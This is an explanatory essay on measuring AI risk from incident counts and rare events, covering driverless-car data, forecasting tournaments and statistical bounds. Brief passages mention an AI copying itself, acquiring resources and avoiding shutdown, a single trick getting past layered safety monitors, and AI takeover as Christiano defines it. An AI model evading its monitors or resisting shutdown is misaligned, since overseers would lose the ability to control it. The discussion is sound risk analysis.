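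The two monthly series were also weakly correlated, at 0.123, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Shifting the series by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, so reporting delay was not the main problem. An algorithm for detecting abrupt changes in level found five in the California data and three in the AIID, and only two coincided.

The test may slightly understate the database's accuracy. The AIID included crashes of Teslas under human supervision and some events outside California, so the two records did not cover quite the same events. Even so, an analyst using only the AIID could not have known how far the rises and falls in its counts differed from those in incidents on the road.

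Mileage data provide only weak statistical evidence that the cars were getting safer. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of AIID incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues attribute the count to growing deployment rather than growing danger. That is plausible, but if there were no real trend in the rate, random variation would produce one at least as strong as this decline about 27% of the time.

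Reading the reports worked better than processing the counts. The team set aside the Tesla incidents and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in risk would come mainly from how much they drove. The remaining reports then pointed to three turning points:

- Waymo's first recorded incident in California, in February 2016
- a June 2022 collision that showed Cruise had begun operating there at scale
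- the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, after which Cruise left the market

The team says these events marked two of the most important boundaries its statistical analysis had found, around the period of greatest risk. This is encouraging but informal evidence. The researchers who read the reports also analysed the California data, so this was not a blind test of what outside experts could do. They also recovered changes in deployment, the exposure term of the equation, but could not tell from the reports whether a mile in a self-driving car had become more or less dangerous.

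There is no compulsory record of deepfake incidents. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, using Google searches to adjust for public attention. They measured exposure by the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted level of incidents jumped in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump still appeared when they changed the model's settings.

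It is less clear what rose, because GitHub stars measure how many programmers like a tool, not how many fakes people make with it. The team also used judgement to choose the final label. Under the six-phase rules, the period after the jump counts as "endemic and mitigated", but the team chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had lastingly reduced the risk.

### Forecasting the count itself

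Some forecasters predict incident counts directly, without estimating a rate. The winning entry in a November 2025 forecasting hackathon projected that the AI Incident Database (AIID) would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030.

The team fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals. A Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a period when they happen independently at a given average rate. The regression lets that average grow by a constant percentage each year, and the team allowed that percentage to change in 2021, when the count began to climb faster. The team then removed any decline from the projection.

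If incidents followed a Poisson distribution with an average of 200 a year, 95% of years would fall between about 172 and 228. AI incidents vary more because they come in clusters, for example when a new tool sets off a wave of scams or an editor searches one country's newspapers. In both case studies, Abraham and colleagues found that the variance was 12 to 14 times what a Poisson distribution predicts. If yearly totals had the same excess variance, the 95% range would be about 100 to 300. The hackathon team therefore simulated growth with a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for spread.

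It then tested the model on three past years, using only data from before each one, and compared it with a simple rule that scaled up the average of the previous three years.

| Year | Model's forecast | Simple rule's forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | Closer than the model | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 128 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 160 | 215 |

The model's average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for the simple rule, but the simple rule was closer in every year except 2024. The model's forecasts were too low in all three years.

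The team described its 90% prediction intervals as well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten should contain the true value. All three test years fell inside the intervals, but the team had adjusted the intervals' width using those same years, and a slightly narrower setting missed 2023. Even without that adjustment, three successes would be weak evidence, because intervals that contain the true value only 70% of the time would still cover all three years about a third of the time. The tests also covered forecasts of no more than one year ahead, while the headline forecast extends five years.

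The headline figure of "6 to 11 times" also uses an inconsistent baseline. The team divided its interval for 2030, about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, by 215, which it described as the 2025 figure. But its own table gives 215 for 2024 and a forecast of 302 for 2025. Measured from 302, the projected increase by 2030 is 4 to 8 times.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, 20% more than the forecast of 302, even though the forecasting team already had data for much of that year. The database also keeps adding incidents to past years, so the count being forecast can rise after the forecast is made. Stanford's figure for 2024 is 233, up from 215 in the forecasting team's data.

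The forecasts by incident type were less accurate. The team expected misinformation incidents to rise from 40 to 64 in 2025, but Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that they fell. The team also expected incidents involving malicious actors to fall from 83 to 76, but in the earlier version of the MIT tracker, 57% of 2025's incidents were in that category, which would be about 200 of the 362. Changes in labelling may explain part of the gap.

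The median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents, counted by the year in which they happened. The roundups by Atherton list 257 new entries for February to July, an annual pace of 514, which is above the forecast but includes incidents from earlier years. In a run of 122 of these entries (Incidents 1471 to 1592), 72 are dated 2026, 47 are dated earlier and 3 have no date. If the same share applied to all 257, about 150 would describe events from 2026, an annual pace of roughly 300, which is below the forecast. Editors will keep adding 2026 incidents through 2027 and beyond, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right.

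Even a perfect forecast of recorded incidents would not establish the level of risk. Atherton told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. The median forecast is for the count to grow 6.3-fold between 2025 and 2030. If use of AI grows tenfold over that period and reporting stays the same, harm per use will have fallen by 37%. If use triples and reporting doubles, harm per use will have barely changed. If use only doubles and reporting stays the same, harm per use will have roughly tripled. The hackathon model cannot distinguish between these scenarios because it contains no data on use or reporting.

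## What zero, one or a few events can establish

Hundreds of AI incidents are recorded each year, so the main doubts about their rate concern reporting and exposure. Catastrophes, by contrast, are hard to overlook, so the count of zero is reliable, but a count that small is consistent with a very wide range of underlying rates.

### The rule of three

Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of r per year, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of seeing none in T years is then

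P(no events) = e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 ÷ T

By the statistical rule of three, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of bad reactions is about 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500.

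People have used chatbots widely for about four years, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, without a catastrophe. The upper bound is therefore 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, 53% of years would contain at least one. By the usual statistical standard, four quiet years are not enough to rule out a better-than-even chance of a catastrophe next year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but they must base that view on other evidence. Getting the bound below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

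The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.75, four years with no events would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.75, since calculating that would require a prior.

Counting conversations instead of years makes the bound look smaller but doesn't improve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people held a trillion conversations over the four years. The bound is then 3 catastrophes per trillion conversations. If people hold another trillion next year alone, the bound for that year is 3 catastrophes, four times the bound from counting years. When use grows quickly and risk grows with it, past years without a catastrophe are less reassuring than their number suggests.

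### One event, three events

Once events have occurred, the same reasoning gives a lower limit as well as an upper one. After one event, the upper limit is the expected number of events at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing one or fewer, and the lower limit is the expected number at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more.

| Events seen | 95% interval for the expected number | Rate per year, if seen over four years |
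|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.006 to 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.15 to 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 1.2 to 4.6 |

(The upper limit for zero events is 3.7 here, not 3, because these intervals leave 2.5% at each end while the rule of three leaves the whole 5% at the top.)

A first event proves that such events can happen, so it raises the lower limit on their rate above zero. It hardly narrows the range, because the upper limit is still 220 times the lower one. With three events the ratio is 14, and with ten it is about 4.

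Small counts are also weak evidence of a trend. Suppose one serious AI break-in comes to light in one year and three in the next. If the underlying rate has not changed, each of the four was equally likely to fall in either year. At least three would then fall in the second year 31% of the time, so the increase could easily be due to chance. All four would fall in the second year 6% of the time.

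### The prior supplies most of the answer

For a Poisson rate, the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, work like an imaginary past record of a events in b years. After n real events in T real years, a forecaster simply adds the two records together:

mean rate = (a + n) ÷ (b + T)

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) used this method to work out what a period of operation without failure shows about safety-critical software. Three priors applied to the four quiet years give very different results.

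| Prior | Imaginary record | Mean rate after four quiet years | Chance of a catastrophe next year | Mean rate if one catastrophe had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 event in 0 years | 0.25 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Jeffreys | Half an event in 0 years | 0.125 | 11% | 0.375 |
| Informed | Half an event in 100 years | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.014 |

The flat prior gives equal weight to every rate, so rates between 100 and 101 a year count as much as rates between 0 and 1. This favours very frequent catastrophes, even though it sounds neutral. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice among statisticians, gives more weight to lower rates. It also gives consistent answers whether the forecaster works with the rate or with the average time between events.

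The highest of the three estimates is about 50 times the lowest, although all three use the same record. Under the informed prior, four years without a catastrophe reduced the estimate by only 4%, from 0.5% to 0.48% a year. A forecaster who reports a risk of 0.5% a year on this basis is reporting the prior almost unchanged, and so has to justify the base rate chosen for it. A single catastrophe would triple the informed estimate. The estimates would converge eventually, but slowly. After 300 years without a catastrophe, the flat prior would give 0.33% a year and the informed one 0.125%.

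Littlewood and Strigini showed that if we start from ignorance, represented by a flat prior, a system that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running for the same period again. Four years without an AI catastrophe would thus imply a 50% chance of one in the next four. They also considered an engineer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The engineer can reach the required confidence only by more or less believing before the test that the system meets that target.

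### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a similar question in the 18th century: how confident should someone be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far? His answer, the rule of succession, is that after n successes in n trials the next trial will succeed with probability

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If each quiet year counts as a success, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of another after four of them, which leaves a 1/6 chance, or 17%, of a catastrophe next year. This is close to the 20% from the flat gamma prior, largely because Laplace's rule also uses a flat prior. It starts by treating every probability of success as equally likely, which amounts to having already seen one success and one failure. A forecaster using it would therefore have given the first year of chatbots a 50% chance of catastrophe.

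The result also depends on how the forecaster divides up time, even when the facts about AI are the same. Counting the four years as 48 monthly trials gives a 49% chance of a catastrophe in the next four years, while counting them as a single four-year trial gives 33%.

Littlewood and Strigini used the rule to ask how far to trust a new product when every earlier product of the same development method has been safe. If an AI company has released ten models without a catastrophe, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will cause one. A safe eleventh release would lower the chance for the twelfth only to 1 in 13. Littlewood and Strigini thought such figures were probably optimistic for new software, because the rule assumes that each trial resembles the last.

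### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far assume a constant rate. If only the last six months are comparable, because developers have replaced their earlier models, T is half a year and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 catastrophes a year. The risk may also have changed gradually. Suppose it has doubled every year. The four years without a catastrophe then count as only 1.9 years at last year's level of risk (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛), and the upper bound for next year is 3.2. If better safeguards have instead halved the risk every year, the four years count as 15, because the early years were more dangerous, and the bound for next year is 0.1. Four years without a catastrophe are not enough to determine which trend is correct.

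A repair also makes a system's past safety record weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, with no limit on how much worse. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without trouble. By that standard, a company that retrains a model to remove a dangerous behaviour should not count the old model's full record of safe operation as evidence that the retrained model is safe.

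Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when there are several events. If three of the 2026 intrusions shared a single cause, for example, the interval for one event (0.03 to 5.6) would describe the evidence better than the interval for three (0.6 to 8.8).

Larger counts also need to be corrected for clustering. Abraham and colleagues found as much excess variance in AI incident counts as clusters of about 12 incidents would produce. If 120 incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the expected count is 99 to 144, but if they form ten clusters of 12, it widens to 58 to 221.

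Forecasters also have to decide which systems are comparable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a sample of past products may misrepresent the population it came from, and that the new product may not belong to that population at all. More data reduce only the sampling error. They found that no convincing measure of similarity existed for deciding, for example, whether software that lands a plane automatically is similar enough to software that flies it throughout. Comparing a chatbot with an agent that can run code is at least as hard, even when both use the same underlying model.

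A good record can also end abruptly. The computerised switches of the US telephone network reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Proving very low failure rates by testing

Aviation engineers have faced these limits for decades. A common requirement for airliners is that a catastrophic failure condition occur less than once per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

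*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test for a very low failure rate. Its example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure per 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

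Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed, which engineers hoped would work better, can still require an impractical amount of testing. In Butler and Finelli's example, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. Debugging gets slower because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew almost 12-fold.

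Some faults almost never appear in testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If 1.8 million copies of the program were running at once, such a fault would cause an error somewhere about once a day. AI models also run in very large numbers of copies, so users can discover failures that a developer had no realistic chance of finding before release.

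Redundancy seems to offer a way to establish a very low failure rate without very long tests of the whole system. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same run. If the versions fail independently, that happens about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours.

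But independence is itself a claim about very rare events. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. The experiment is not feasible for highly reliable versions. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once per 100,000 hours on average and fail together once per 10 million hours. After a century of testing, the engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred.

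AI developers who rely on layers of safeguards face the same difficulty. If three monitors each miss one dangerous action in a thousand and their errors are independent, all three will miss one in a billion. If the same trick gets past all of them, the rate could be as high as one in a thousand.

Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they could establish the airliner-grade failure rate in 16 days. Flight control software processes ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then about the test itself, including whether the simulation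 is faithful and whether the software that checks the results can detect a failure.

Reliability can still be measured for some systems. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits on what can be measured, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers have attributed to them. They think the limit depends on the system, the available evidence, and how much confidence the decision requires. A developer may well be able to show that a model gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations of a certain kind, because about 30,000 representative conversations without a failure would be enough.

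### Driverless cars, where the miles did accumulate

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. Google's 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

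To estimate the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20%, a fleet of a hundred would have to record about 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

People still debate the argument. In a 2025 mailing-list exchange quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and stated its main condition, that neither the car nor how people use it changes.

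Google's project became Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That was easily enough to show a reduction in injuries. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even a count as small as 3 can settle a question when the alternative would have produced a much larger one, and here the upper end of the interval around 3 is only 8.8, far below 58.

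*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the road-safety research institute IIHS, supports the main finding. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing incidents that a human driver would probably not have reported to the police, IIHS counted 64 crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. At the human rate there would have been about 200, well above the 95% interval of 49 to 82 around the observed count. In Austin, the crash rate was 4% higher than for humans, but the sample was too small for that difference to mean much. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

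Whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers remains unsettled. Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. The company says its mileage is too small to compare fatal crashes separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. At 5 million miles a week, a fleet would take about 34 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles needed for a reasonably precise death rate.

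Waymo also combines the records of successive software versions, although the analysis assumes that the system doesn't change. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data would leave too little for each version. The pooled figures are good evidence about the service people have been using but weaker evidence about the next version, which Waymo assesses separately before release.

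Most of the evidence that settled the injury question came after the cars were carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had asked whether developers could prove safety before release, and the later record is consistent with their answer. Society could wait for the injury data because each crash harmed only a few people and human drivers were causing crashes anyway. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no established human rate for comparison and cannot wait for catastrophes to accumulate.

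### Catastrophes that leave nobody to count them

If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to record it, so people will always find zero such events in their past, whether the risk is high or low. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be seen.

In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that people underestimate catastrophic risk because they can only observe a past that allowed them to exist. A simple version of the argument imagines 100 planets like Earth. A giant disaster strikes 50 of them, and intelligent life survives or later evolves on only 5 of those. Observers therefore exist on 55 planets, the 50 without a disaster and these 5, so only 9% of the planets with observers have a disaster in their past. If the observers take that 9% as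 the chance of the disaster, their estimate will be less than a fifth of the true 50%. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2010 and called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow".

One response is to look for evidence that does not depend on our survival. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the fact that Earth formed relatively late. If cosmic catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them. This gives an upper bound on the rate of catastrophes, but only natural ones, so it does not apply to AI.

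Other philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, deny that survival biases the estimate at all. An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might hold this view. A prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Survival is likewise more probable if the world is safe, so it is evidence of safety even though no one could have observed the alternative.

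The disagreement is about whether our own existence counts as evidence, and for AI we can calculate how this affects the estimate. Suppose dangerous episodes happen at a constant rate, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and survivors record the rest as near misses. If they have recorded three in four years, the simple estimate is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 episodes a year. Someone worried about the anthropic shadow would divide this by 0.9, because survivors see only nine-tenths of the episodes on average, and get 0.83. Thomas's side would add that survival is itself evidence for a lower rate. In this model the two adjustments cancel exactly, so the estimate returns to 0.75.

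The choice therefore hardly matters for a short record with a modest chance of extinction per episode. It would matter a great deal if 90% of episodes were fatal, because the estimates would then be 0.75 and 7.5. If a catastrophe killed millions but left most people alive, survivors would record it, so this bias does not affect the four-year count of zero for such events.

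## Choosing a base rate

Four years without a catastrophe barely change a risk estimate, so the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's starting base rate. To find a base rate, the forecaster needs a set of similar past cases. But every new case is similar to the cases in several different sets, and the outcome was more common in some sets than in others.

Motor insurers have to choose a base rate for every applicant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 22-year-old nurse wants to insure an old estate car. Each year 9% of drivers under 25 have a crash, compared with 4% of nurses and 3% of people who drive old estate cars. She belongs to all three classes, and the insurer can't tell from these figures which one is right for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Looking only at young nurses with old estate cars doesn't solve it, because the cases are more like hers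 but there are fewer of them. The insurer may have had only six such customers, which is too few to give a reliable crash rate even if none of them crashed.

Insurers can manage the choice of reference class because they can check their classes against next year's claims, and because the choice often makes little difference. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of crash risk might vary by 20% depending on the dataset. Estimates of political events can vary much more. The paper quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

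### One question, several classes

The table shows the probability, under each of six reference classes, that AI will kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used this threshold to compare AI with other dangers, from war to solar storms. For classes with no such event, the calculation uses Jeffreys' prior.

| Reference class | Events that killed over a million people in a year | Chance in ten years |
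|---|---|---|
| Years of widespread chatbot use | 0 in 4 years | 47% |
| Years since AI research began in 1956 | 0 in 70 years | 6.5% |
| Industrial accidents | 0 in 100 years | 5% |
| Arrivals of transformative technologies | 0 in 5 arrivals | 8% |
| Wars | 2 in 100 years | 18% |
| Natural pandemics | 4 in 100 years | 34% |

The first two rows are based on the same record, which contains no catastrophes. The chatbot figure is high because the forecast covers a period two and a half times as long as the record. Starting the count in 1956 reduces the figure to a seventh, but for most of those 70 years AI programs had no means of hurting large numbers of people.

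Industrial accidents resemble AI accidents because both involve a company running a complicated system behind safeguards, under pressure to make money. But a chemical plant can poison only the people near it, while copies of an AI model run all over the world. Accidents involving products that spread, such as a harmful new drug or contaminated food, may be a closer match. Samotsvety's forecasters put the chance of an accidental biological or chemical disaster of this size at 2.4% per decade, with individual estimates from 0.8% to 10%.

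There is no agreed list of transformative technologies. The table uses steam power, electricity, nuclear fission, the computer and the internet, none of which killed a million people in any year of its first decade. If another forecaster's list of five included one that did, the estimate would be 25%.

Samotsvety counted the two world wars as the wars, and Covid, HIV/AIDS and the influenza outbreaks of 1957 and 1968 as the pandemics. The Spanish flu of 1918 fell just outside the hundred-year window, and extending the window to include it would raise the pandemic figure from 34% to about 38%.

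Neither of these rows is about AI. A forecaster might argue that AI is a danger comparable to war and adopt the 18% directly. Alternatively, AI might cause some of the next century's wars. If it caused one in ten, the chance of an AI-caused war on this scale would be about 1.8%, lower than any figure in the table.

Forecasters who agree on the reference class can still disagree about the rate. Solar storms are physical events with more than 150 years of records, yet Samotsvety lists estimates from 0.7% to 17% for the chance of one as large as the 1859 storm in the next decade. The lowest estimate comes from fitting a curve to recent storms, and the highest from a version of Laplace's rule that also counts a storm in 1921.

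For AI itself, six of the group's forecasters gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined these into a figure of about 10% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that gives less weight to high values. An ordinary average would have been 17%. One forecaster explained the reasoning behind an estimate that works out at 40%. It started from a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years. A million deaths had a 70% chance if superintelligence arrived and a 20% chance if it did not:

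0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

This forecaster counted deaths in wars fought with AI as deaths caused by AI. Another forecaster with the same view of the future would give a lower estimate if they counted only deaths from AI systems acting against their operators' wishes.

### What forecasters do with this freedom

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Nobody could check forecasts for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

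The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. The median AI expert gave this a 12% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster 2.13%. The gap was proportionally wider for the chance that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", which experts put at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

Participants who best predicted the others' forecasts tended to estimate lower risk. Among AI experts, the median for the top fifth was 3% instead of 12%. This might be a reason to trust the lower figures, but the top fifth was only five people. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, also notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, which would help them predict each other's answers.

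*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, to find out why they disagreed. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

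The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Debate does not explain all of that drop, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

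The sceptics and the concerned group both described the past fairly, but they started from different reference classes. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group noted that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.

Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

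The participants also looked for questions whose answers might reduce their disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, about 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveyed for the ninth time between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death within five years of "more than 10% of the people alive at the start". This is close to the 2022 definition, so the medians can be compared. The panel answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which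 it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' long-range estimates did not obviously rise over four years of fast-improving AI, although the two panels had different members and only the later one answered by scenario. Assuming rapid progress multiplies that panel's estimate by 5 for 2050 and 2100, and by about 12 for 2030.

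The panel also forecast whether AI would cause a much smaller event by the end of 2050, with "at least 50 people" killed or $100 billion in damage. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would happen by 2035, which implies a probability of roughly 31% to 35% by then. The other question's threshold, ten percent of humanity, is about 800 million deaths, or 16 million times as many. A headline about "the risk of an AI disaster" could therefore refer to either event unless it states the threshold.

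Some thresholds mix different kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Because a financial loss alone could qualify, these figures don't measure the chance of mass deaths.

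One of the highest current estimates comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". A week earlier, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but the definition does not require it.

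Christiano's estimate relies more on a forecast of AI progress than on any past frequency. If developers do not slow down, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three, and the risk of takeover well above 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, then the chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists is more than 30%. Critics could dispute either the one in three or the 30%, but the 30% is much harder to test in advance.

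### The argument that these numbers should not guide policy

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but he also says that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, especially when the restriction harms some people more than others. A ban on releasing open AI models, for example, would hurt the companies and researchers who rely on them, so an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction can support such a ban only if someone can explain where the estimate came from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to these forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions.

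They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all of them fail here.

The first is to use past frequencies. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The same objection applies to every row of this section's first table, because all of those events happened when nothing was more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class, but think AI extinction is much further from any precedent than even the Greek case.

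The second method is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it would do, and thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

Forecasters are left with personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants in the 2022 tournament mostly speculated as anyone might, without quantitative models. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on a graph.

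Track records cannot show which forecasters to believe about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. If the events' true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher under a logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

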